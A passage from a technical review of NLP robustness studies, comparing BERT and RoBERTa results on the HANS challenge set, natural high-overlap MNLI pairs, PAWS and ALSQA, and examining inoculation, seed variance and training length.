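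BERT's accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS rose from 19% to 100%. These resemble the swaps it was trained on, but use different words and simpler sentences. The table shows how much training on the 1,215 swaps helped with other constructions. The last two columns give the average of BERT's accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs.

| Construction | Non-entailed, before → after | Entailed, before → after | Average before | Average after |
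|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 | 87.5 |
| Relative clause | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 | 86 |
| Conjunction | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 | 73.5 |
| Passive | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 | 40 |

For prepositional phrases and relative clauses, BERT gained much more on the non-entailed pairs than it lost on the entailed ones, so it became better at telling the two labels apart. If it had started rejecting more hypotheses at random, it would have lost about a point on the entailed pairs for each point gained on the non-entailed ones. The swaps contained nothing that would teach BERT what a relative clause means, so its improvement supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis, that BERT already had the grammar but didn't use it for inference. On passives, however, BERT gained 12 points on the non-entailed pairs but lost 33 on the entailed ones.

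Transfer to the other two parts of HANS was weak. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% for the subsequence heuristic and from 13% to 18% for the constituent heuristic. One exception was pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. The rise from 28% to 73% covers one sixth of the test, and BERT's accuracy on HANS as a whole improved only from 57% to 62%.

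Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs alone can suggest that the failure has nearly disappeared, even when overall accuracy has fallen. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to BERT's input during fine-tuning. Its accuracy on HANS fell from 52% to 47%. BERT had previously answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs, but it now answered "non-entailment" for 86.6%. These figures imply that its accuracy rose from about 7% to 84% on non-entailed pairs and fell from about 97% to 10% on entailed pairs.

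### More data of the ordinary kind

Even a large amount of extra data does little good if it has the same bias as MNLI. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on MNLI. They then trained it on up to 73,080 more pairs, either from MNLI or generated by a second Llama model that had been trained to imitate MNLI. Neither kind of data consistently improved its accuracy on HANS.

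This may be because few of the model-written pairs contradict the overlap heuristic. By their count, the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 3.9% of the entailed pairs, 0.1% of the neutral pairs and 0.2% of the contradictions. A set of 73,080 pairs with equal numbers of each label would contain about 940 pairs that support the heuristic and only about 90 that contradict it. Min and colleagues achieved much more with 405 pairs, all meant to contradict it.

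Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased training set, in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. As the model trained on it, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero. So extra training can strengthen or weaken the overlap heuristic, depending on the examples.

### Learning the format instead of the phenomenon

The main objection to inoculation, made by Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) in *Diversify Your Datasets*, is that the standard procedure takes the extra training examples and the test examples from the same source. If accuracy rises, the model may have learned the phenomenon, or it may have learned something peculiar to that source, as the recurrent network did with "false is not true". Rozen and colleagues propose varying one property at a time between the training and test examples, so that a model can succeed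 only if what it learned carries over.

They tried this with BERT on two phenomena. One is the dative alternation, the choice in English between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". They turned 28 MNLI sentences into templates and had crowd workers suggest phrases to fill the slots. One resulting premise is "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land." An entailed hypothesis moves Italy to the end ("to lend some of their land to Italy") or leaves it out. A contradictory hypothesis leaves out the land, so the allies have promised "to lend Italy".

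The contradictory hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, so this test resembles the subsequence part of HANS. After training on MNLI alone, BERT failed it in the same way, labelling 99.9% of the entailed pairs correctly but only about 2% of the contradictory ones.

Ordinary inoculation seemed to work. With 4,000 examples, BERT's accuracy on the contradictory pairs rose to about 90%, while its MNLI score fell by about two points. Rozen and colleagues then separated simple premises, with fewer than 16 words, from complex ones, with more than 25 words and the verb deeper in the sentence. BERT did well on simple sentences after training on either kind. On complex sentences, it did worse if it had trained only on simple ones. Changing the verb between training and test made much less difference, so what BERT had learned wasn't tied to particular words.

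The second phenomenon was comparing numbers. For example, if a table has 3 apples on it, it has more than 2. BERT started at about 40% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing among three labels. It improved greatly with 10,000 examples and was nearly perfect with 100,000, although its MNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points. By the standard reading, the problem was mainly a gap in the training data.

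The controlled split suggested that extra training does not remove the failure. Rozen and colleagues trained BERT on examples with numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Even after 20,000 training examples, its accuracy on the new ranges stayed below 70%, although it did well on new examples from the old range. They suggest that BERT mostly memorised pairs of numbers, and conclude that the model has an inherent weakness.

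That conclusion seems too strong. The 20 numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, so each pair would appear about 50 times on average in 20,000 examples. BERT could therefore succeed in training by memorising the pairs. The result shows that BERT didn't learn the general rule from such a narrow sample, but it might learn it from a wider one. In the earlier experiment, where accuracy became nearly perfect, the numbers ranged from 2 to 999.

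Researchers have used the same kind of check in question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. One well-known challenge set adds a misleading sentence to the end of the passage, and Liu and colleagues suspected that inoculated models just learned to ignore the end. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, tested this by shuffling the sentences. After standard inoculation with 700 examples, their model's F1 score, which here measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, rose from 71.0 to 81.3 on the challenge set but only from 69.1 to 73.9 on the shuffled passages. About half of the improvement disappeared when the misleading sentence could be anywhere. The remaining improvement may also be overstated, because they don't mention excluding the training questions from the test.

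Newer models can also learn an unintended rule from a small sample. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic examples that fitted two rules equally well. The model followed one rule in 65% of the test cases and the other in 35%.

The objection applies more strongly to training on HANS templates than to training on swapped MNLI sentences. A model trained on 30,000 HANS-like pairs has already trained on the same short sentences and constructions that appear in the test. Min and colleagues trained on sentences from MNLI and tested on HANS, so their training and test sentences came from different sources. BERT can't have reached 83% on relative clauses by memorising the format of HANS, because it never trained on HANS examples.

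### What a closed gap proves

If extra training closes the gap, a model of this type can tell the challenge examples apart, at least when they resemble the extra training data. For BERT, this rules out the idea that HANS is simply too hard. But the model still fails for anyone who uses it without the extra training.

A closed gap also doesn't show whether the original model lacked the necessary knowledge or just didn't use it. Either is possible when the extra training uses 30,000 examples from the test's own templates. But when 405 swapped sentences improve accuracy on relative clauses, it is much more likely that the model had the knowledge and didn't use it.

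Closing the gap by training on HANS examples does little to explain why HANS and the natural subset disagree, because the examples could either discourage RoBERTa-large from using the overlap heuristic or teach it rare constructions it didn't know. Improvement on constructions left out of the extra training would be better evidence for the heuristic, since learning about swaps or prepositional phrases shouldn't teach a model an adverb it doesn't understand. When BERT was trained on other constructions, it improved a great deal on adverbs and relative clauses, which favours the overlap heuristic. It improved very little on passives, where missing knowledge remains a plausible cause.

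These experiments used BERT-base, and neither McCoy and colleagues nor Min and colleagues report how the extra examples affected accuracy on natural high-overlap pairs. A useful next experiment would add the 405 swapped sentences to RoBERTa-large's training data and test the model on both HANS and the fully overlapping pairs in MNLI. If accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose in both without a matching loss on the entailed ones, the model probably had the same fault on both tests, and the natural subset missed it because of its 0.8 threshold.

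## Does the verdict depend on which training run is tested?

Some of the HANS scores in this debate come from a single training run, and fine-tuning involves chance. Fine-tuning adds a new final layer to BERT, called a classifier, which turns its output into one of the three labels. The random seed, a number that sets the training program's random choices, determines the classifier's starting weights and the order of the sentence pairs. If a different seed gives a very different score, a single run is weak evidence about the model.

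### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs each. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same training pairs, differing only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the pairs.

Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The table shows the spread, in percent, for each construction in this part of HANS.

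| Construction | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 18 |
| Subject-object swap | 0 | 66 | 17 |
| Conjunction | 12 | 72 | 15 |
| Relative clause | 9 | 67 | 14 |
| Passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The high scores don't just come from copies answering "non-entailment" more often. Every copy scored at least 93% on the entailed lexical overlap pairs, so the copy that scored 55% on the non-entailed pairs averaged at least 74% across both labels, where chance is 50%.

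The best and worst copies trained on exactly the same data. MNLI and BERT's pre-training together must therefore contain enough information for a model to get two thirds of the swaps right, so the phenomenon can't simply be missing from the data. The evidence in MNLI could still be so thin that some copies learn from it and others don't. McCoy and colleagues have a similar explanation. They think many different solutions fit MNLI equally well, so the starting weights and the order of the pairs decide which one a copy learns.

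This argument doesn't apply to five of the fifteen constructions, including passives and reduced relative clauses, because no copy scored above 5% on any of them. BERT may well lack the knowledge they require, as the experiments with extra training also suggested for passives.

Some natural pairs are just as hard. All 100 copies got the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI development pairs wrong. In one of these pairs, a man leaves a horse called Whitebelly behind and borrows another called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. Twelve of the hypothesis's thirteen words occur in the premise, so the pair would meet the 0.8 threshold for the natural subset.

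### Why HANS scores vary more than MNLI scores

HANS has three times as many pairs as the MNLI development set, so we might expect its scores to be steadier. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why they aren't. For a test with N pairs, let Cᵢ be 1 if a run labels pair i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of the accuracy between runs is then

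Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all i < j

The first term comes from predictions that change independently of each other, and it shrinks as the test grows. The second comes from pairs that a run tends to get right or wrong together, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove it.

Zhou and colleagues estimated both terms from ten runs of BERT. The standard deviation of the score on HANS as a whole was 1.51 points, but it would have been only 0.10 if the predictions had varied independently. The corresponding figures for MNLI were 0.24 and 0.18. The 30,000 pairs in HANS therefore give about as steady a score as 130 independent pairs would, since 30,000 / (1.51/0.10)² is about 130.

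Predictions on HANS pairs are correlated because the pairs come from templates. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations, they found blocks that matched the templates. Results on tests made from natural text usually varied less between training runs. For example, on EQUATE, an NLI test about quantities, BERT's standard deviation was 0.66 points on the part drawn from real sources and 3.47 on the synthetic part.

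The overall HANS score also hides most of the variation, because a 12-point change on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs changes it by only 2 points.

### Longer training and larger models

Training length can matter even more than the seed. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS after one epoch and six. They trained each model six times, varying the seed and learning rate, and reported the median. The table gives accuracies in percent.

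| Model | MNLI, 1 → 6 epochs | Entailed, 1 → 6 epochs | Non-entailed, 1 → 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 |

RoBERTa-base improved by 67 points on the non-entailed pairs, while its MNLI accuracy rose by 1.2 points. It still labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, so it had learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart. A researcher would conclude that the model followed the overlap heuristic after one epoch but mostly didn't after six.

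By contrast, BERT-base's accuracy rose by 40 points on the non-entailed pairs but fell by 35 on the entailed pairs, so the average of the two only went from about 50% to 53%. The model mostly just answered "non-entailment" more often. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap by the gap between the two accuracies, which fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points. But a model that guessed at random would have a gap of zero, so a small gap is a good sign only when both accuracies are high.

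The verdict also depends on model size. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large already scored 81.4% on the non-entailed pairs, compared with 9.7% for RoBERTa-base, although their MNLI scores were only 1.9 points apart. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning from rare examples, an ability they acquire in pre-training. To test this, they ranked 3,000 recent Wikipedia sentences by the probability other language models assigned them. They then compared the pre-trained models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words better, on the most and least probable fifths. RoBERTa-large's perplexity was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on the probable sentences and 33% lower on the improbable ones. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the same ability produces the better HANS scores.

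In Tu and colleagues' training curves, BERT-base improves slowly on both HANS and natural high-overlap pairs. Here too, the data stayed the same, but HANS accuracy kept rising until around the tenth epoch, long after MNLI accuracy had levelled off. The model's training error on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero.

Longer training doesn't help equally on all parts of HANS, however. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 epochs and kept the version with the best MNLI accuracy. Averaged over both labels, BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9%. They think the parts differ because 85% of the fully overlapping counterexamples in MNLI are lexical overlap cases.

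This may partly explain why Rajaee and colleagues gained so little from training for twenty epochs instead of three. They measured accuracy on all the non-entailed pairs, most of which belong to the other two parts. Their comparison also started later than Bandel and colleagues', at three epochs, so their models may already have made much of the improvement by then.

Even the number of epochs is an incomplete measure of training length, because the number of updates per epoch depends on the batch size. Bandel and colleagues updated the model after every 32 pairs, or about 12,300 times per epoch. *UNMASK* used 1,024 pairs per update for BERT-base, so five epochs made only about 1,900 updates. Having so few updates could help explain why BERT-base averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in *UNMASK*. But RoBERTa-base reached 80.5% on the same pairs with about 4,400 updates, far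 fewer than Bandel and colleagues made in one epoch, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation either.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Within a single run, the score also depends on which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the researcher tests. Zhou and colleagues found that HANS accuracy fluctuated throughout training while MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve. Researchers usually pick the checkpoint with the best MNLI accuracy, but MNLI accuracy is a poor guide to which one will do best on HANS.

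Zhou and colleagues used 80% of the HANS pairs to choose BERT's checkpoint and the other 20% to test it. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.57 to 1.51 points. Choosing a poor checkpoint therefore explains some of the low scores, but little of the variation between runs.

### Seed variation in recent work

The random seed still makes a large difference in 2026. *UNMASK* reports averages and standard deviations over three seeds for models trained in the ordinary way. The table gives percent accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in each part of HANS.

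| Part of HANS | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 80.5 ± 5.5 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 30.2 ± 6.7 |
| Constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |

For BERT-base on lexical-overlap pairs, the standard deviation of accuracy across training runs is as large as the average. Methods for reducing the bias can raise the average without making the runs more alike. With one such method, BERT-base averaged 54.3% on these pairs, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points.

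Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters, estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If we apply the same calculation to *UNMASK*'s 9.8 points, the interval runs from about 5 to above 60, which is higher than the standard deviation of percentages can be. In the 35-billion-parameter model, changing the seed made more difference than any tested change to the data or training method.

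Scores on ordinary tests can also be unstable across training runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on one entailment task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. On QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the standard deviation was only about 0.4 points. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), RoBERTa's accuracy on one dataset averaged 51.0% over ten seeds and varied by 2.2 points, but the share of positive cases it found varied by 25.6 points. Overall accuracy can stay stable while performance on individual labels changes a lot, as it does on HANS.

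*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair and found that results were mostly stable across three seeds, but its scale would hide most of the variation seen on HANS. The median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale deliberately compresses scores near or below chance, which is 50%, so the range from 5% to 55% that McCoy and colleagues found for BERT would count as a difference of only 0.13.

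### Sampling error in a natural subset

Natural pairs are more varied than HANS pairs, but there are far fewer with high overlap and no entailment. Rajaee and colleagues found 6,350 of these in one part of the MNLI training set. The development set is a fortieth the size of the whole training set, so a rough estimate is that Joshi and colleagues had at least about 160.

Suppose that a model labels 150 of 160 such pairs correctly, or 93.8%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on pairs of this kind, where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96:

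[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9375 and n = 160, this becomes

(0.9375 + 0.0120 ± 0.0394) / 1.0240

which runs from 88.9% to 96.6%. Even 160 pairs are therefore too few to measure a small gap between the two labels precisely.

The uncertainty is much greater for fully overlapping pairs, which are most comparable to HANS. Tu and colleagues counted 727 such pairs in the training set, which implies about 18 in the development set. If a model got nine of those right, the interval for its accuracy would run from 29% to 71%. The model could be nearly as bad on these pairs as BERT is on HANS, or it could be fairly good.

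*UNMASK* includes a real subset this small, the 87 neutral pairs with a negation in one MNLI development set. With ordinary training, RoBERTa-base averaged 71.3%, or 62 correct pairs, and the formula gives an interval from 61% to 80%. Three methods for reducing bias each raised the average to 77.0%, which is only five more correct pairs.

These intervals account only for chance in which pairs are in the subset. They don't include variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 5 points for RoBERTa-base on the 87 pairs.

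For HANS, with 15,000 non-entailed pairs and a score of 56.2%, the same formula would give a margin of less than one point. That is misleadingly small because the pairs come from only fifteen templates, so the margin doesn't measure how the model would do on other constructions.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would test the same checkpoints on both HANS and the natural subset, so that seed and training length are the same for both tests. It would also repeat the training several times. With a standard deviation of 12 points, as for BERT on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, estimating the average to within 5 points takes about 22 runs. The comparison would also report results separately for each label and each part of HANS.

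The choice of random seed is very unlikely to explain the gap between RoBERTa-large's two scores. The model averaged 77.1% on the whole of HANS in Tu and colleagues' experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over five seeds. If it labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly, as it did for Joshi and colleagues, it must have scored about 54% on the non-entailed pairs, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. That is close to the 56.2% that Joshi and colleagues found, and more than ten standard deviations below the 93.6% on the natural subset.

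Which part of HANS is tested matters much more. On the lexical overlap part alone, Bandel and colleagues' RoBERTa-large scored 92.4% on the non-entailed pairs after six epochs, almost the same as on the natural subset. Joshi and colleagues' model scored 56.2% across all three parts. If it did equally well on the lexical overlap part, it must have averaged about 38% on the other two.

HANS gives the three parts equal weight, but MNLI doesn't. If we weight them by Tu and colleagues' count, with 85% for lexical overlap and 15% for the rest, the model's score on the non-entailed pairs rises from 56% to about 84%. With Bandel and colleagues' one-epoch score of 81.4%, it would rise to about 76%. The calculation combines different groups' models and assumes that the natural subset has the same mix as the fully overlapping training pairs. Still, it suggests that more than half of the 37-point difference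 could come from how often each kind of counterexample appears in the two tests.

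## Does the same conflict appear in paraphrase detection and reading comprehension?

Shared words can mislead models in other tasks too. Two questions with the same words usually ask the same thing, and a passage that contains most of a question's words may well contain the answer. Tests of both shortcuts suggest that the conflict between HANS and the natural subset isn't limited to NLI.

### Paraphrase detection and PAWS

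In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. A standard dataset is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labeled as duplicates or not.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) point out in *PAWS* that QQP contains few pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". About 1,000 QQP pairs use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Tu and colleagues count only 247 same-word pairs in QQP that are not paraphrases, about a third of the 727 fully overlapping counterexamples they found in MNLI, a dataset of similar size.

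To make more of these pairs, Zhang and colleagues started from real sentences in QQP and Wikipedia. A program tagged each word with its part of speech and marked the names of people, places and organisations. It then refilled each position with a word or name from the same sentence that had the same tag. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" has two adjectives, so it can become "Can a good person become bad?" A language model scored the possible results, and the program kept the best new sentence s′ only if

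LM(s′) ≥ LM(s) − 3.0

where s is the original sentence and LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives a sentence. If these are natural logarithms, the new sentence could be at most about 20 times less probable than the original. Only about 3% of the candidates passed.

Annotators then checked 16,280 sentences generated from Quora questions, accepting 10,699, correcting 3,626 and rejecting the rest. Five annotators judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair were paraphrases, and Zhang and colleagues kept the 12,665 pairs on which at least four annotators agreed.

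Swapping words usually changes the meaning, so for Wikipedia, PAWS adds pairs made by back-translation, in which a program translates a sentence into German and back into English. The Quora part has no back-translated pairs because the program handled its questions badly. The results below are for the Quora part, which has 11,988 training pairs and 677 test pairs, unless I mention Wikipedia.

PAWS avoids some of the objections to HANS. Its sentences come from real text, and a swapped question has nearly the same grammar as a question that somebody asked. The method favours sentences with two interchangeable words, and such sentences are probably longer than average. But if a model fails on "Can a good person become bad?", unfamiliar grammar is an unlikely reason, because only the pairing of the question with its swapped version is rare.

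### Models that accept almost every pair

Tu and colleagues trained several models on QQP and tested them on both datasets. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.0 | 39.5 |

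Other groups found even lower scores for BERT on PAWS, 33.5% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 32.2% in that of Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues.

The models score about as badly as they would if they nearly always answered "paraphrase". According to Bandel and colleagues, only 28.2% of the PAWS test pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always gave that answer would score 28.2%, and one that never did would score 71.8%. After six epochs of training, their RoBERTa-large recognised 94.8% of the paraphrases but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases. ELECTRA-large, the best model they tried on PAWS, got only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases right. By contrast, RoBERTa-large trained for six epochs on MNLI scored 92.4% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS.

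BERT answers "paraphrase" too readily, and it also ranks the pairs poorly. Zhang and colleagues measured its ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model gives paraphrases higher scores than non-paraphrases. BERT reached 35.1%, compared with about 28% for random ranking. A stricter cut-off for answering "paraphrase" would therefore have done little to separate the two kinds of pair.

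### The missing natural subset

We'd also need a model's accuracy on natural QQP pairs with high overlap, separated by label, to make a comparison like the one in NLI. Nobody seems to have published this. A test limited to pairs with exactly the same words would also be very small. Tu and colleagues counted 247 non-paraphrases of this kind in the training set, and at the same rate the development set of 40,430 pairs would have only about 27.

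The nearest substitute defines high overlap much more loosely. Peinelt, Liakata and Nguyen (2019), in *Aiming beyond the Obvious*, measured how much the words of the two questions in each pair differ, then split QQP at the median. The half with more overlap contains 94,632 non-paraphrases, such as "what is meant by 'e' in mathematics?" and "what is meant by mathematics?" They call these pairs and the 41,691 paraphrases in the other half "non-obvious".

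Peinelt, Rei and Liakata (2020), in *GiBERT*, report that BERT's F1 score was 0.902 on the whole QQP test set and 0.860 on the non-obvious pairs. That score combines both kinds of non-obvious pair, but we can use it to work out the most mistakes BERT could have made on the high-overlap non-paraphrases. The formula is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of paraphrases the model recognises, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of non-paraphrases it wrongly accepts. For a given F1, FP is largest when the model misses no paraphrases. If P is the number of paraphrases in the group, the maximum is

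FP = P × (2/0.860 − 2) ≈ 0.33 P

Every non-paraphrase in this group has high overlap. BERT wrongly labelled at most 14% of these natural pairs as paraphrases if the test set has the same proportion of paraphrases as QQP as a whole, and at most about 25% if it has equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

BERT can't have done nearly as well on the non-paraphrases in PAWS. Its overall accuracy was 36.1%, so if it recognised 95% of the paraphrases, it labelled only about 13% of the non-paraphrases correctly. Even if it recognised none of the paraphrases, it would have labelled only 50% of the non-paraphrases correctly. The conflict found in NLI therefore seems to appear in paraphrase detection too.

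The cause could also be similar. Only a few hundred non-paraphrases in QQP have exactly the same words, so in nearly all of the 94,632 pairs, one question contains a word that the other lacks. That word may be enough to determine the label, as in the MNLI subset with its threshold of 0.8. PAWS pairs made by swapping have no such word.

Natural pairs may also contain clues that a newly swapped question lacks. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) cites evidence that models can predict QQP labels from how often a question appears in the dataset and which other questions it shares partners with.

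The labels of the natural pairs are also doubtful. When Peinelt, Liakata and Nguyen judged 100 random QQP pairs themselves, their agreement on the high-overlap non-paraphrases was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That figure comes from only 16 pairs, but it suggests that high overlap makes non-paraphrases hard for people to judge too.

### Why PAWS stayed hard when HANS did not

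Larger models and longer training improved accuracy much more on HANS than on PAWS. To find out why, Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, much as in inoculation. They used about 12,000 examples from each and measured how accuracy on the remaining examples rose with the amount of training data. On HANS, every model quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach about 90% even with all the training data.

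Tu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the longer and more complex sentences in PAWS. The longer sentence in each pair averages 20.7 words in PAWS and 9.2 in HANS. The average parse tree height is 11.4 in PAWS and 7.5 in HANS, which means that phrases are nested more deeply in PAWS. Within PAWS, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base did worse on longer sentences and on those with taller trees. In one of the harder pairs, the first sentence is "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the second has "poor" and "rich" swapped, so a model has to keep track of which adjective belongs to which condition.

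The learning curves exaggerate how much easier HANS is to understand than PAWS, because part of the difference is due to how repetitive HANS is. HANS has only thirty templates, so 12,000 training examples include about 400 from each, and the test set uses the same templates. When McCoy and colleagues withheld templates from training, BERT averaged only 56% on the withheld non-entailed templates. PAWS has no templates for a model to learn, because each pair comes from a sentence somebody wrote.

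Zhang and colleagues added the PAWS training pairs to the QQP training data. BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, while its accuracy on QQP stayed at 90.5%. The PAWS accuracy of a simple model that compares the two questions' words and pairs of neighbouring words rose only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT needed many examples to learn the distinction. After 6,000, the area under its precision-recall curve was only about 74%, and it was still rising with the full set. By comparison, about 400 swapped sentences gave BERT most of its improvement on the lexical overlap part of HANS.

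Some of what models learn from PAWS applies to other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, a much smaller network than BERT, on QQP and the Quora part of PAWS, then tested it on the Wikipedia part. Its area under the curve was 70.5%, compared with 46.0% without any PAWS training and 92.9% with training on Wikipedia pairs. Training on the Quora pairs thus produced about half the gain that training on Wikipedia pairs did, which shows that DIIN had not just learned the style of the Quora pairs.

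### A few hundred pairs in the ordinary data

Tu and colleagues also found that the rare counterexamples in QQP matter, but are too few to make a model reliable. When they trained BERT-base on QQP together with three NLI datasets (MNLI, SNLI and HANS), its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then repeated the training with some of the data left out.

| Data left out | Accuracy on PAWS (%) |
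|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9 |
| 228 same-word non-paraphrases from QQP | 38.2 |
| 228 random pairs from QQP | 44.3 |
| 727 fully overlapping non-entailed pairs from MNLI | 44.3 |
| 727 random pairs from MNLI | 45.0 |
| All of HANS | 45.3 |

Leaving out 228 pairs, less than 0.1% of QQP, removed most of the improvement. The counterexamples in MNLI made little difference, so the NLI data seem to have helped BERT learn from these few pairs rather than reducing its reliance on overlap in general.

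Leaving out HANS made almost no difference either. If BERT used a single overlap heuristic for both tasks, training on 15,000 pairs that contradict it should have helped more. What models learn from HANS seems specific to its templates or to NLI, so a good score on HANS is weak evidence of how a model will do on PAWS.

### ALSQA, a test between the two designs

Bandel and colleagues built a reading comprehension test that combines features of constructed tests and natural subsets. They started from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages that don't always contain the answer. A model that relies on word overlap would treat a question as answerable whenever most of its words appear in the passage.

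ALSQA (Analyzing Lexically Similar QA) consists of rewritten questions from the development set that originally shared few words with the passage. Annotators rewrote each question to share more words with the passage while keeping its meaning, and an unanswerable question had to remain unanswerable for the same reason. The overlap had to rise from 0.4 or less to more than 0.85, ignoring names and function words such as "the" and counting different forms of a word as the same. The test has 365 questions, about half of them answerable.

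One passage says that Edward the Confessor made a man called Ralph earl of Hereford. It doesn't answer the rewritten question, "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?", which reverses the roles much as a HANS swap does. But the passage is real, and the problem comes from the original dataset.

The rewriting can make questions awkward, as in "What area maintains the districts University Town and business districts downtown?" But the annotators weren't trying to defeat a model, and they didn't have to introduce a particular grammatical construction.

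The table gives results for ELECTRA models that Bandel and colleagues trained for six epochs to decide whether a question is answerable. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | ALSQA, answerable | ALSQA, unanswerable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 72.9 | 89.7 | 32.6 | 57.1 |
| ELECTRA-base | 83.5 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
| ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 18.8 |

All three models wrongly accept many unanswerable questions, but the largest does so much less often. Its gap on ALSQA is 18.8 points, far smaller than its 51.7-point gap on PAWS, possibly because ALSQA, like the natural subset of MNLI, doesn't require complete overlap. A question word missing from the passage can therefore still indicate the correct label.

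ALSQA could have isolated the effect of overlap, because each question exists in two versions with the same meaning and the same correct answer, one with low overlap and one with high overlap. If a model rejected the original version of an unanswerable question but accepted the rewritten one, the change in wording would be responsible. But Bandel and colleagues don't report scores for the original versions. Models may do worse on unanswerable questions at any level of overlap, so we can't tell how much of the gap the rewriting caused.

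### Do the two kinds of test favour the same training method?

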